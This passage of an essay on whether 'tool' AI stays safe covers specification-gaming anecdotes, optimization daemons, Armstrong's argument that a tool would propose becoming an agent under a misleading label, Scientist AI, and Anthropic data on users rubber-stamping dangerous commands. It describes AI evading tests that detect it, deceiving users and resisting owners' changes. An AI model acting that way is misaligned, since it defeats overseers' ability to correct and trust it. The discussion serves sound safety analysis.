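| Little difference between a program's output and the answers stored in text files | A program that deleted the answer files, which gave it and its rivals perfect scores |
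| Low stress on a landing aircraft as a cable brakes it | A braking force so large that the simulator's number rolled over to zero |
| Wins at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board | A first move so far away that opposing programs ran out of memory and crashed |

Lehman and colleagues explain that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the job. Suppose that a real repair of the sorting program turns up once in a billion random changes and the empty-list trick once in a million. A search that stops at the first perfect score would then return the trick about 999 times in 1,000. The real odds would differ, because evolution builds on earlier candidates instead of generating each one from scratch. A faster computer would only find the trick sooner, so the researchers needed a better test.

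A better test usually solved the problem, though sometimes it took several attempts. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster so that he could study something else. His system measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then rose again. Because the test always used the same inputs, organisms had evolved that stopped replicating when those inputs appeared. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, but the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some of them passed. He finally fixed the problem by tracking replication rates down each line of descent and removing any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. In another case, physicists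 searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon got a result with all the atoms stacked on a single point. They corrected their energy model, got a result that broke a different physical law, and gave up the collaboration.

Lehman and colleagues picked these anecdotes because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often searches go wrong. It does show that a criterion that looks clear to an expert can leave out things the expert never thought to mention, and that even a weak, blind search can find the gap. This strongly supports Bostrom's worry about unintended solutions.

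The deleted answer files also matter for Karnofsky's two-step tool, which relies on the assumption that working out the best action has no effects of its own. The faulty program did its damage during the search, because the only way to score a candidate was to run it on a real computer. Engineers can guard against this by running candidates on an isolated machine, but only if they anticipate the problem.

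### When a search manages its own work

None of these programs made a plan, so they aren't evidence for the other half of Bostrom's argument. Gwern, who calls the same worry "planning how to plan", considered it mostly theoretical until GPT-3 turned out to be good at playing the role of an agent. GPT-3 learned to do this by imitating people, whereas Bostrom's argument is about systems that search for ways to satisfy a criterion.

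The danger Bostrom describes arises only if the process managing the search has dangerous options to choose from. AlphaGo modestly manages its own search, but its options are all sequences of moves on a Go board, so however strong it becomes, it will not plan to buy computers to help it search. One reader in Grace's discussion group on Bostrom's book similarly defined a tool as an algorithm whose outputs fall within a narrow, well-understood and obviously safe range.

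Bostrom suggested limits of this kind for oracles. An oracle could work from a stored snapshot of the internet, use a fixed number of computational steps and shut down after one answer. But he saw a problem with telling a machine to use only its "designated resources". As the machine learned more about the world, it might replace the concepts its designers had used, much as chemists gave up phlogiston, and the rule might no longer mean what the designers intended. This problem is serious if the machine has to interpret the rule, but much less serious if something else enforces the limit. Another member of Grace's group proposed putting a meter and a circuit breaker on the power supply, which would work whatever concepts the machine used.

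The same person wanted the machine to log its computations and auditors to check parts of the log that the machine could not predict. A critic imagined a machine that claimed to lack the resources for a hard question while secretly using them for something else. The proposer answered that the log would include failed attempts too. The critic also asked whether auditors could still spot deception in the log of a very complicated computation, and that question remained open.

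Such limits take little effort when designers can fix the options in advance, but reviewing each choice takes much more. Grace observed in *Superintelligence 15*, her December 2014 note on oracles, that things could get very slow if a person had to understand every decision an AI made about its internal resources. People are therefore likely to stop checking the search manager well before they stop checking the answers.

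A tool also gains options as people make it more useful. A research assistant allowed to run its own experiments and rent machines for them can consider getting more computers because its users gave it that option. Bostrom's argument seems weak for a sealed question-answerer with a fixed budget, but fairly strong for a tool that has to gather information itself.

### Optimization daemons

Bostrom's search manager pursues the programmer's criterion too well. Around 2016, on Arbital, Yudkowsky described a search that produces something with a different criterion. He called the thing produced an optimization daemon.

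His main example was humans. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more descendants, and in our case it produced brains that can plan. For a long time, pursuing what people wanted, such as food, sex and status, usually helped them leave descendants. After people invented contraception, they kept pursuing these things even when doing so did not lead to children. Evolution works like a search with one criterion, but it produced planners with other goals.

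Training can be seen as a search through possible networks for one that answers questions well, and it may find one that does so by pursuing an aim of its own. If pursuing that aim leads to good answers during training, the search will keep the network because it scores well. Yudkowsky called an optimizer that arises this way a daemon, and suggested ways to prevent one, such as using a search too weak to create it or limiting the search to designs too simple to contain it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, formalised the idea. It calls the outer search the base optimizer and the optimizer it finds a mesa-optimizer, and treats whether the two have the same objective as a separate problem.

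Daemons make Bostrom's preferred solution less attractive. He wanted an agent whose values sit in a known place where programmers can inspect them, but that helps only if no other part of the system has values. It is easier to be sure of this in a hand-written program than in a neural network produced by training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can simply read what a network's parameters mean, and that developers still don't know how to set an agent's goals to avoid unwanted behaviour. The agents companies have built since 2014 are mostly neural networks, so they lack the visible criteria that were supposed to make an openly designed agent safer than a tool.

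The evolutionary example is only an analogy, and it fits tools poorly. Natural selection worked on creatures that had to act to survive, and planning helped them do so. A network trained to label photographs gains little from having aims. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for tasks where good answers require planning, such as strategy or research.

### Whether a tool has to be a search

An older argument of Yudkowsky's, which Grace quoted in the oracle note, underlies all this. Yudkowsky argued that an oracle needs goals to decide how to think, although people who propose one often say that it needs none because it merely answers questions. It has to choose what to learn and pick one answer out of all possible answers. Someone who says "7:30" when asked the time doesn't feel that a goal was involved, but they wanted to answer, turned their head and read a watch they had bought for the purpose.

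Grace was less sure that a useful tool must work this way. Bostrom seemed to assume that a powerful tool would be a search process, and she thought this was closer to a definition of intelligence than a discovery about it. Her example was a machine that hears what someone plans to do and describes the main consequences. It searches in a loose sense, because it has to produce an unusually apt description out of all the possible ones. But it selects the description for its accuracy, not its effect on the world. It might not even compare alternatives, since it could turn what it hears into a description in one long calculation.

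She also distinguished how far a system pursues goals from how much say people have in what it does, two properties that people tend to confuse. A system could score low on both. Her example was an "autonomous tool" that continually reads scientific papers and turns them into accurate, engaging books, without trying to bring about any particular outcome. She thought such systems were plausible only for a limited range of tasks, where designers can supply nearly all the direction in advance.

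Grace's most useful reply addressed a worry about persuasion, which a commenter described in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*. If the machine counts the user's reaction as part of the result, an apparently harmless search for the cheapest solution becomes a search for the solution and the way of reporting it that together cost least. Grace pointed out that designers can avoid this by having the machine search for a plan, not a message. The table gives invented numbers for a machine that plans paperclip production.

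| | Paperclips if users follow the plan | Chance that users follow it | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan that sounds dreadful | 1,000 | 10 percent | 100 |
| Plan that sounds pleasant | 600 | 90 percent | 540 |

A machine that searches for the best plan compares the numbers in the first column and prints the dreadful plan, which its users will probably reject. A machine that searches for the best message compares the numbers in the last column and prints the pleasant plan. The message-searching machine would also get a higher score by making a bad plan sound pleasant, but the plan-searching machine would not, because its score is calculated as if users will follow the plan.

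Grace acknowledged that users might still fail to notice something terrible in a plan, though at least the plan would not have been designed to hide it. Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* describes another problem. Almost any plan works better if a superintelligent machine oversees it, so a machine that scores plans honestly will favour those in which people keep coming back to it for advice. Armstrong later went further and argued that the best plan is often to turn the tool into an agent.

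Other readers thought the danger came from opacity. One had used general-purpose constraint solvers, programs that look for values satisfying a list of conditions, and was confident that no agent would emerge inside one. Anyone who pauses a solver halfway can work out exactly what it will do next, even though they can hardly predict the final answer. This reader suspected that agents could emerge only inside searches nobody can follow, such as those using neural networks.

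A LessWrong commenter made a similar argument about speed. A pocket calculator is far better at arithmetic than any person, and Google Search answers questions that would take someone a lifetime, but neither is in danger of starting to act independently. Each carries out a defined process, and running it a million times faster doesn't turn it into a different process. The commenter thought the most promising way to make powerful tools was to run well-understood procedures very fast or in huge numbers at once.

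Both arguments are convincing for the programs they describe, but the most capable AI systems have not come from well-understood procedures. Researchers trained large neural networks to get systems that write essays and computer programs, and nobody specified how those networks work. One participant in Grace's discussion, who had liked the idea of an AI without goals, said Christiano had persuaded them that programmers might try to write one and fail. That would be a strange bug in ordinary software, but less strange in a program produced by training.

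### Planning inside a language model

Language models can be used to test whether planning can appear without anyone designing it, because they write text piece by piece and their basic training only rewards predicting the next piece. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025. They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and examined its internal activity before it began the second line.

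Patterns of activity standing for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared before the model had written any of the line, which it then ended with "rabbit", so it had not waited until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. To check that these patterns affected what the model wrote, the researchers suppressed the one for "rabbit", and the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme.

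So the model had chosen how the line would end and arranged the words to get there, though nobody had programmed it to plan. This makes it harder to claim that a predictor only reacts to what came before, and it supports Bostrom's expectation that planning can arise as a by-product. But the plan covered only the model's own words in one line of verse. It included no attempt to gain resources or avoid interruption, and the experiment gives no evidence that the model had a lasting aim of its own, as a daemon would.

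### Scientist AI

The most detailed recent design for an AI that remains a tool is Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural network research, and his co-authors propose a system that explains the world without acting in it. They identify three "pillars" of agency: intelligence, affordances (the actions available to a system) and goal-directedness. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so taking away any one would remove most of the danger. Their design keeps the intelligence, tries to eliminate goal-directedness and, as a backup, severely limits affordances.

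The definition of a goal here is stricter than the everyday one. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when nothing in the evidence requires it to. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities is not, but it acquires a preference if its designers count mistakes about one category double. A language model that has only learned to predict human text also has no goal, but it acquires goals when developers train it to follow instructions and please raters. Even before that training, a user can write a goal into the prompt and have the model continue as a person with that goal would.

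Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the data and weighs them by how well they fit and how simple they are. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and gives the probability that the answer is correct, averaged over the theories. Scientist AI is a fuller version of Grace's machine that describes consequences.

Several features should keep agency from emerging:

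- Training changes only the system's internal parameters, using a fixed body of data. Nothing the system causes in the world can improve its training score, so it has no reason to influence the world.
- Each question has a single correct probability, given the theories. A system that gives that probability can't pick an answer for its effect on the reader.
- The system keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes it hard to pursue a plan over time.
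- Extra computation counts against a theory if it doesn't help explain the data. Bengio and colleagues expect this to disfavour theories that carry a hidden agenda, which makes it a partial answer to the worry about daemons.

An AI that only makes accurate predictions can still influence events. Suppose a widely trusted AI forecasts a 95 percent chance that a bank will fail. Customers withdraw their money, and the bank probably fails. If the AI had forecast 5 percent, they would have left their money in, and the bank would probably have survived. Either forecast becomes accurate once it is published, so the AI in effect decides whether the bank fails when it picks one. Bengio and colleagues propose asking for the probability in an imagined world where the AI does not exist or affects nothing. That question has only one right answer, but the answer may be less useful because customers want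 to know about the world they live in.

Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make their system both more accurate and safer, because it would bring the system closer to the one correct solution. Bostrom, by contrast, thought that a stronger search was more likely to turn up a dangerous plan. Their expectation depends on training getting reasonably close to that solution, and they acknowledge that a real neural network will only approximate it. They compare the search for good theories to finding every mountain in the world with an altimeter and poor eyesight, where a searcher who hasn't visited every spot may have missed a peak. They suggest starting from all existing human theories and measuring how uncertain the network is, but there is no guarantee that its errors will be harmless.

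They also want the system to deliberate longer on difficult questions by looking for short explanations that reduce its uncertainty. The system would then be searching over ways to use its own time, much like the search Bostrom worried about, but its options would be statements to consider rather than actions to take. The limit on affordances therefore matters a good deal, even if the system has no goals.

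Bengio and colleagues set out a research plan rather than a finished system, so nobody could yet test most of these claims. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to pursue the idea. The plan's first step is to adapt an existing language model to act as a guardrail, which estimates the chance that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high.

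Karnofsky had in mind a tool that people could ask for plans of action. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking Scientist AI for such a plan could bring back the risks that come with instrumental goals, because picking plans that are likely to succeed resembles maximising a reward. A user could also repeatedly ask it what an agent would do next and have other software carry out each answer. Bengio and colleagues would have a second copy of the system screen such questions and answers, but they add that technical measures alone cannot prevent this kind of misuse.

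## How a tool and its users together come to act as an agent

Bengio and colleagues worried that a user could have other software carry out an AI's answers. This takes very little programming. Karnofsky's tool and agent differ only in whether the last step summarises the best action or carries it out. He left this choice to the programmers, but anyone with the finished tool can also make it by adding a step that carries out the recommended action, without changing the tool's code.

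### The loop

In plain pseudocode, the addition looks like this:

```
repeat:
    data = observe the world
    action = ask the tool for the best action, given the goal and the data
    carry out the action
```

Suppose a shop uses a tool to set prices. If the owner asks once, the tool recommends a price and stops. If the shop runs the same tool in a loop, each round takes in what has changed since the last one. When a rival undercuts the shop, the tool recommends a response, and when a supplier refuses an order, it recommends another supplier. Because the loop repeats, the system as a whole keeps working towards the owner's goal and finds ways around obstacles, even though the tool itself may have no memory and nobody programmed it to persist.

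The idea goes back to the 2011 emails between Karnofsky and Tallinn. Tallinn called the added code a trivial "master" program and gave the extreme example of one that repeatedly asks an oracle which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car unless they manage to connect the car to it, which he thought was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". When Tallinn later asked whether adding such a loop would be trivial, Karnofsky replied "Probably though not definitely", because a program that only sends data may achieve less than a healthy, well-funded person.

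Self-driving cars and Google's cooling system show that reasonable people do find it tempting to let software act without human approval. Karnofsky's point about sending data is stronger, since a loop that acts on a tool's output can do only what its last line of code allows. But Omohundro's imagined web business could rent out computers and hire people just by sending data, so a loop with this limit may still be able to do a great deal.

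Karnofsky also argued that a selfish owner would want to decide for himself whether to act on the machine's plan. He wrote that if he were greedy and had such a machine, he might run a loop that improved its predictions, but the loop would end by displaying a plan to him, and the last thing he would want is for the machine to act on its own. This is plausible for an owner with one huge decision to make and a lot to lose, but less so for a firm that makes thousands of small decisions and loses money with every minute of delay.

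A person can stay in the loop by approving each action. The last line then becomes "if the user approves, carry out the action". If the user approves everything, the condition is always true, so the loop does what it did before, only more slowly, with the user as its execute step.

The difference between an agent and a tool with a user therefore depends on how often the user refuses the tool's suggestions and whether they refuse the right ones. The table uses invented numbers for a tool that makes 1,000 suggestions, 10 of them harmful.

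| User | Harmful suggestions refused | Harmless suggestions refused | Approval rate | Harmful suggestions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100 percent | 10 |
| Refuses 3 percent at random | 0.3 on average | 29.7 on average | 97 percent | 9.7 on average |
| Recognises harm | 10 | 20 | 97 percent | 0 |

The random refuser and the careful user have the same approval rate, but the random refuser provides almost no protection. To find out how much protection a human check provides, researchers have to know how people respond to harmful suggestions.

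### Armstrong's argument that tools would recommend agency

Users might also connect the tool because it recommends that they do so. Armstrong made this argument in *Tools want to become agents*, which grew out of a discussion with the researcher Daniel Dewey. He considered a tool that has to find the most effective plan for some goal using only its controller's resources, such as money, energy and social influence. These resources include the tool itself, which is smart and may be able to improve itself. Armstrong concluded that for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and that this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter.

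Suppose a charity asks a program how to spend $10 million fighting malaria over five years. One plan lists how many bed nets to buy and where to send them. Another connects the program to the charity's bank account and suppliers, so that it can redirect nets each week to wherever cases are rising. If the program does this well, the second plan saves more lives, so an accurate ranking puts it first.

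The argument doesn't require the program to want anything, despite the title. One commenter objected that a program able to plan its own conversion into an agent must already be an agent. Armstrong replied that the program might just be ranking plans by quality, with "use this piece of software as an agent" at the top.

The plan may also be less explicit. It could be a complicated scheme that turns the tool into an agent as a side effect, or that copies the tool's software into an agent's design. It could also lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice, which Armstrong called an indirect way of making it an agent. The people then carry out the actions, so nobody has to connect any software.

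One commenter answered that tools do nothing by default. If someone tells a tool to make a million paperclips and stop, it won't create an agent that makes paperclips forever, because such an agent would not stop. Armstrong replied that a tool can obey the order by stopping after it gives its plan, and the plan can still be to turn the tool into an agent. The order ends the current calculation but doesn't limit what people later do with the tool's hardware and software. This is a good reply for Karnofsky's kind of tool, because it only prints its output. A user could ask for a plan that ends with every machine switched off, but they would have to think of including that in the request.

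Other readers thought ordinary requests were already limited enough. Google Maps, for example, gives directions only to the requested destination. Armstrong claimed that anyone who could write a limited goal in the required sense would have solved most of the problem of making AI safe. One reader responded, "I believe I've done that every time I've used Google maps." Another explained that Google Maps is a special case because its engineers have presumably narrowed the possible answers by hand to routes that an ordinary car can legally drive in a reasonable time. Even so, such services have sent drivers into water and across airport tarmac. Nobody has drawn up a similar list of acceptable actions for running a malaria programme.

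The next question was whether the tool would hide what it was recommending. One reader thought it would have no reason to. If asked how to cure cancer, the reader argued, it might well tell its user to remove its restrictions and have it cure cancer, and disguising the plan would only make it less efficient. Armstrong responded by describing a program that looks for the plan most likely to succeed if people implement it. Its two leading candidates would both make it an agent and give it resources, but one is labelled accurately and the other is titled "How to give everyone a hug and a pony". If people begin the accurately labelled plan, somebody will object and stop it. Nobody will object to the mislabelled plan until it is too late, so the program proposes that one.

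Grace's remedy of searching for a plan instead of a message solves only part of this problem. It removes the reward for persuading users to adopt a plan, but in Armstrong's example the objections come while the plan is under way, and an accurate forecast has to include them. Designers would also have to keep the label out of the search, for example by having a separate step write it after the ranking. Even then, the ranking would favour plans that the public is slow to notice.

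Armstrong did not claim to have shown that real systems would behave this way. He thought he could easily construct a toy case in which a tool's best plan was to become an agent, and said the real question was how far this carried over to the real world. A critic expected future tools to develop from earlier generations that had not turned themselves into agents. That is some reassurance, but the argument applies only to tools capable enough to do the job themselves. Earlier tools could not have run a charity better than its staff, so connecting them would not have been the best plan.

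Another commenter asked how anyone could stop people from making a tool more agent-like when each small addition seems like a good idea at the time. This worry does not depend on superintelligence or on anything the tool recommends.

### Google Maps as an agent with a hidden aim

Gwern argued that Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, had already become an agent. The program only shows routes, but people ask for routes in order to drive them. When many drivers follow its advice, they become what Gwern calls "appendages" of the program, and their driving changes the traffic it predicts.

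This can make everyone's journey longer, an effect known as Braess's paradox. Suppose that 2,000 drivers cross a town each morning by one of two routes. One route starts with a narrow road and ends with a wide one, and the other has them in the reverse order. A narrow road takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and a wide road always takes 25 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 10 + 25 = 35 minutes.

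Now an app finds a back street that takes one minute and leads from the end of the first narrow road to the start of the other. A single driver who uses it gets across in 10 + 1 + 10 = 21 minutes, so the app recommends it. Once all 2,000 drivers follow this advice, the journey takes 20 + 1 + 20 = 41 minutes. No driver can save time by going back to the old route, which now takes 20 + 25 = 45 minutes.

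Every driver freely accepted the best available answer, but nobody chose the longer commute, so having a human approve each decision does not mean that a human approves their combined effect. To prevent the jam, the app would have to hide the back street from most of the drivers who asked. It would then choose its answers for their effect on traffic, and it would have a reason to mislead people, which Karnofsky had said Google Maps lacks. Gwern notes that people regularly accuse navigation apps of making traffic worse, especially in Los Angeles, but offers no measurements.

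Gwern also argues that Google's route service acts like a reinforcement learning agent, and calls it a "secret agent" with a hidden reward. The service tries many actions, observes the results in the world and adjusts to get more of a reward. Phones report where their owners drive and how fast, and Google uses this information to improve its routes. Gwern assumes that Google also constantly runs A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users to find out which does better, and that it is trying to increase visits and advertising revenue.

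It isn't obvious whether this aim belongs to the software or to the firm. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay asked more generally, in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, whether an agent might be just a tool of the forces that created it. One way to decide is to imagine that Google's managers wanted fewer accidents instead of more visits. They could choose the versions of the route-finding program that led to fewer accidents, and the program would gradually change, though it might never contain any instruction about visits or accidents. So the aim lies in the choice between versions, which people at the firm control.

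So Karnofsky was right that the route finder is a tool, and Gwern was right that the software, the company and the drivers together behave much like an agent. Gwern's claim is less surprising than it sounds, because firms pursued profits through their customers' choices long before they had software. The claim matters more when a company also automates the choice of actions. YouTube's recommendation system learned from what viewers went on to do, and the aim was built into its training. Employees could still change that aim, but they no longer picked the actions that served it.

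Something similar can happen when developers train a tool on its users' approval. OpenAI trained GPT-3 and GPT-4 partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Gwern notes that raters are easily fooled by answers that are fluent but wrong, or that would take a lot of research to check. Such training favours answers, good or not, that people approve of. A designer may leave the reader's reaction out of the tool's scoring rule, as Grace suggested, but then bring it back by training on ratings.

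### How carefully people check

Gwern expected people to check a tool less the more they used and trusted it, but gave no figures. Anthropic later measured this in users of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs on the user's computer. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described Claude Code's default settings as "purposefully conservative". The agent had to ask before it wrote any file or ran any shell command (an instruction given directly to the operating system).

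Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a controlled experiment on these requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one request on screen, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

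Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. About 17 percent refused when it came early in the session, but only about 5 percent did after 50 or more requests. If refusals are independent, a harmful plan that needs ten such commands would get past a user who refuses 13.6 percent of them about 23 percent of the time, and a user who refuses 5 percent about 60 percent of the time. A plan that needs only one such command would succeed 86 and 95 percent of the time, respectively.

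These testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own code. Testers who had answered 50 requests may also have differed from the rest in other ways. And Anthropic was using the experiment to justify a new product feature, auto mode, in which a program checks each action and blocks risky ones. But the effect is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

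The checking program blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 that it missed. Requiring approval from both the program and the tester would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, even though each command was visibly dangerous and the tester was free to refuse it.

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. The experiment suggests that many of them approve by habit, although the figure alone would also fit careful users, since most requests are harmless. They reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents, so they still use their judgment when deciding what they want done. This is encouraging for Karnofsky, whose tool would present plans rather than a stream of small commands. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, which does not show that they would notice a harmful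 plan, and Armstrong's mislabelled plan would look like a good one.

### Letting the agent run

Many users no longer approve each step an AI tool takes. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions, with data up to early 2026. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of their sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Some of this increase may occur because people who dislike handing over control give up before they reach 750 sessions.

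Anthropic later found that 25 percent of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off as of June 2026, and that 62 percent of users had at some time switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. Many users had thus changed "if the user approves, carry out the action" to "carry out the action", often one exception at a time.

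Experienced users had not necessarily stopped supervising. The Decoder reports that they interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of its work steps, compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This supervision "on the loop" works only for mistakes that people notice in time and can undo. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction. In other software built on Anthropic's models, people had some form of oversight over 87 percent of the agent's actions in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 percent in complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

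Gwern feared that people would also lose the ability to check. Drivers who always follow GPS directions stop learning the roads and can no longer tell when the directions are wrong. Gwern thought such people would eventually introduce more errors than they corrected, and pointed to signs that operational pressure was leading American drone operators to approve decisions without really reviewing them. Gwern did not measure any loss of skill, and Anthropic's figures do not show one. Testers refused fewer commands as a single session went on, but a session is too short for them to forget how to recognise a dangerous command, so the likely causes are habit and tiredness. A human check can also lose its value without any loss of skill, as it did in advanced chess when the programs became stronger than the players correcting them.

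On August 14, 2026, less than five months after describing the cautious default, Anthropic made auto mode the default in new Claude Code sessions for individual subscribers and small teams who had not chosen another setting. The agent now goes back to asking for approval only if the checking program blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

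Claude Code was already an agent before this change, because it carried out its own actions once a person approved them. The change moves the routine job of refusing actions from the person to software, which did it much better in Anthropic's test. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems, but its experiment suggests that approving commands one at a time is a poor way to do this, especially late in a long session.

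## Drexler's case for advanced AI as bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that advanced AI could consist of a great many systems with limited jobs. Some would only answer questions. Others would act by themselves, as Claude Code does when a programmer lets it fix a bug without approving its commands, and it stops when it finishes. None would have to be a general machine with long-range aims. Drexler accepted that people will want agents, but he disputed the further step from many useful agents to one powerful agent that does everything.

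Drexler (2019) presented the case for advanced AI as bounded services in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 210-page report for the Future of Humanity Institute. He called this arrangement comprehensive AI services (CAIS). A service is a task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program.

### Drafts and talks

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a London talk with the same title as his report, Drexler (2018) recalled discussing AI safety around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, who chaired his doctoral committee and told him to write his thoughts up. Drexler did so in a series of Google Docs, which he shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to debates among AI safety researchers. He also presented the argument at OpenAI, DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute. By his account, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg remarked after the talk there that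 the usual disaster stories assume a superintelligence "without common sense".

On 3 January 2019, Drexler presented the model at a workshop in Puerto Rico. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), his slides for the talk, describes it as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". He predicted how AI would develop and also recommended that developers keep to that path, so a critic could reject the forecast and still accept the advice.

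### Automating research without a self-improving machine

Drexler started from the fact that AI systems are products of research and development, which consists of many tasks. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate the research tasks that people still do. One program might design networks, another might tune their training, and a third might test the results. Each automated task speeds up the rest, so progress may become very fast without one machine rewriting itself, which is how most earlier writers had imagined it.

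Drexler's examples included the architecture searches by Zoph and Le. He acknowledged that people still had to define what such programs searched through. The searches were weaker evidence than he thought, since random search later did nearly as well, but his argument depends only on the general trend towards automation.

Drexler separated the system that develops a product from the product. Software companies already do this when they release programs that stay fixed until the next version. People find the separation unnatural because a person learns and works with the same brain, though an expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard problems. Self-driving cars show the advantage of learning centrally. If 100,000 cars each drive 30 miles a day, their maker collects 3 million miles of experience daily, which a single car would need about 270 years to collect. The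 maker trains better driving software on all of it, tests the new version and sends it to every car.

Gwern argued that systems learn better by acting, and the cars do have to act to produce the data, so a fixed collection of old data would be worse. But no individual car has to learn anything, and its maker can check each version before release.

In Drexler's model, AI gains general ability by adding services, and one of those services is building new ones. When a client describes an unfamiliar job, other systems design, train and test something to do it. This addresses Bostrom's argument that programmers could never write a special program for every job in the economy. Drexler liked to say that the "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) serves the same purpose as the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

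### What makes a service bounded

Drexler's favourite example is translation. The system translates a sentence and the task is over. It would benefit from knowledge of chemistry, history and human psychology, perhaps at a superhuman level, but this knowledge gives it no reason to gather resources or protect itself, because neither would improve the translation.

A narrow goal by itself doesn't keep a system bounded. Drexler recalled Minsky's example of a machine whose goal is to play the best possible game of chess and that converts every resource it can reach into chess-playing hardware. The task also needs limits on time and resources, and the system's score should account for what it consumes.

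Suppose a design service is looking for a cheaper factory layout. It starts with $10,000 worth of computing, and each doubling of the computing saves the client another $1 million. If the service is scored only on savings, more computing always raises its score. If the score also subtracts the cost of computing, the service stops after seven doublings, at $1.28 million, because the eighth would cost another $1.28 million and save only $1 million. Optimising harder for this second score makes the service better at stopping when more computing would cost more than it saves.

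The calculation fails if the service can use computers without a penalty to its score. Developers have to set the penalty, and Drexler noted that they can set it above the market rate for computing to discourage unwanted behaviour. He also recommended penalising side effects that people would care about. Competition rewards firms for cutting their own costs, but it may not reward them for penalising harm their software does to strangers.

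Drexler expected the same pressure to remove unwanted thinking, so that efficient components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This partly answers Yudkowsky's worry about daemons. Training will tend to remove a hidden aim that wastes a lot of computing, but it may leave one that uses little or that helps the system do well during training.

Reinforcement learning fits into the model as a way of producing services, because the finished system can do its job without receiving any reward. The model also includes agents. In his London talk, Drexler said he would call a system an agent if it plans, interacts with the world, and is best thought of as directed toward goals, and he counted self-driving cars as agents that people want. He also described how reinforcement learning could go badly wrong. A system with full internet access that was told to maximise the money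 in certain accounts could bet on a company's shares falling and then crash a power grid.

### A factory built in two ways

A company might want a bicycle battery factory within two years for at most $200 million. Drexler's structure for engineering design fits this case, and the table extends it to construction and operation.

| Stage | What the service does | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Turns the company's wishes into a plain description | The company accepts the description |
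| Specification | Turns the description into figures for output, cost and emissions | The figures are complete |
| Design | Generates layouts, simulates them and scores them | It has used its computing budget |
| Criticism | Looks for faults and for anything people would object to | It has reported on each layout |
| Construction | Orders parts and directs machines | The building passes inspection |
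| Operation | Runs the production line within set limits | A new version replaces it |

The design service returns several layouts, perhaps one that is cheap, one that is clean and one that the company could expand later, and the company's managers choose among them. The critics include a model trained to predict human approval from news, law, fiction and other records of how people react to events. It might predict that people would object to lorries passing a school every morning, even if the specification didn't mention schools. This partly answers Armstrong's fear that a summary would leave out whatever its designers forgot. But the model judges a description of the plan, so it can't detect a problem that the description omits. Several critics working from the full design would be harder to mislead.

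Now suppose that the company gives the whole project to a single agent, with instructions to build a factory and produce as many batteries as possible. The agent still has to interpret the request, generate designs and test them. As Drexler wrote, "hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away". But one aim now governs every stage and continues after the factory opens. The agent therefore has a reason to choose a town that is unlikely to shut the factory down later, to buy up suppliers, and to prevent its owners from changing its instructions. A service that only designs layouts would gain nothing from these actions.

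A company using AI services may still want resources, better technology and survival. Drexler accepted that the pursuit of these things appears throughout a competitive economy, even if no single machine pursues them. He compared this to a tropism, such as a plant's growth towards light. In his model, much of the danger therefore comes from the aims of the people who use the machines rather than the aims of the machines.

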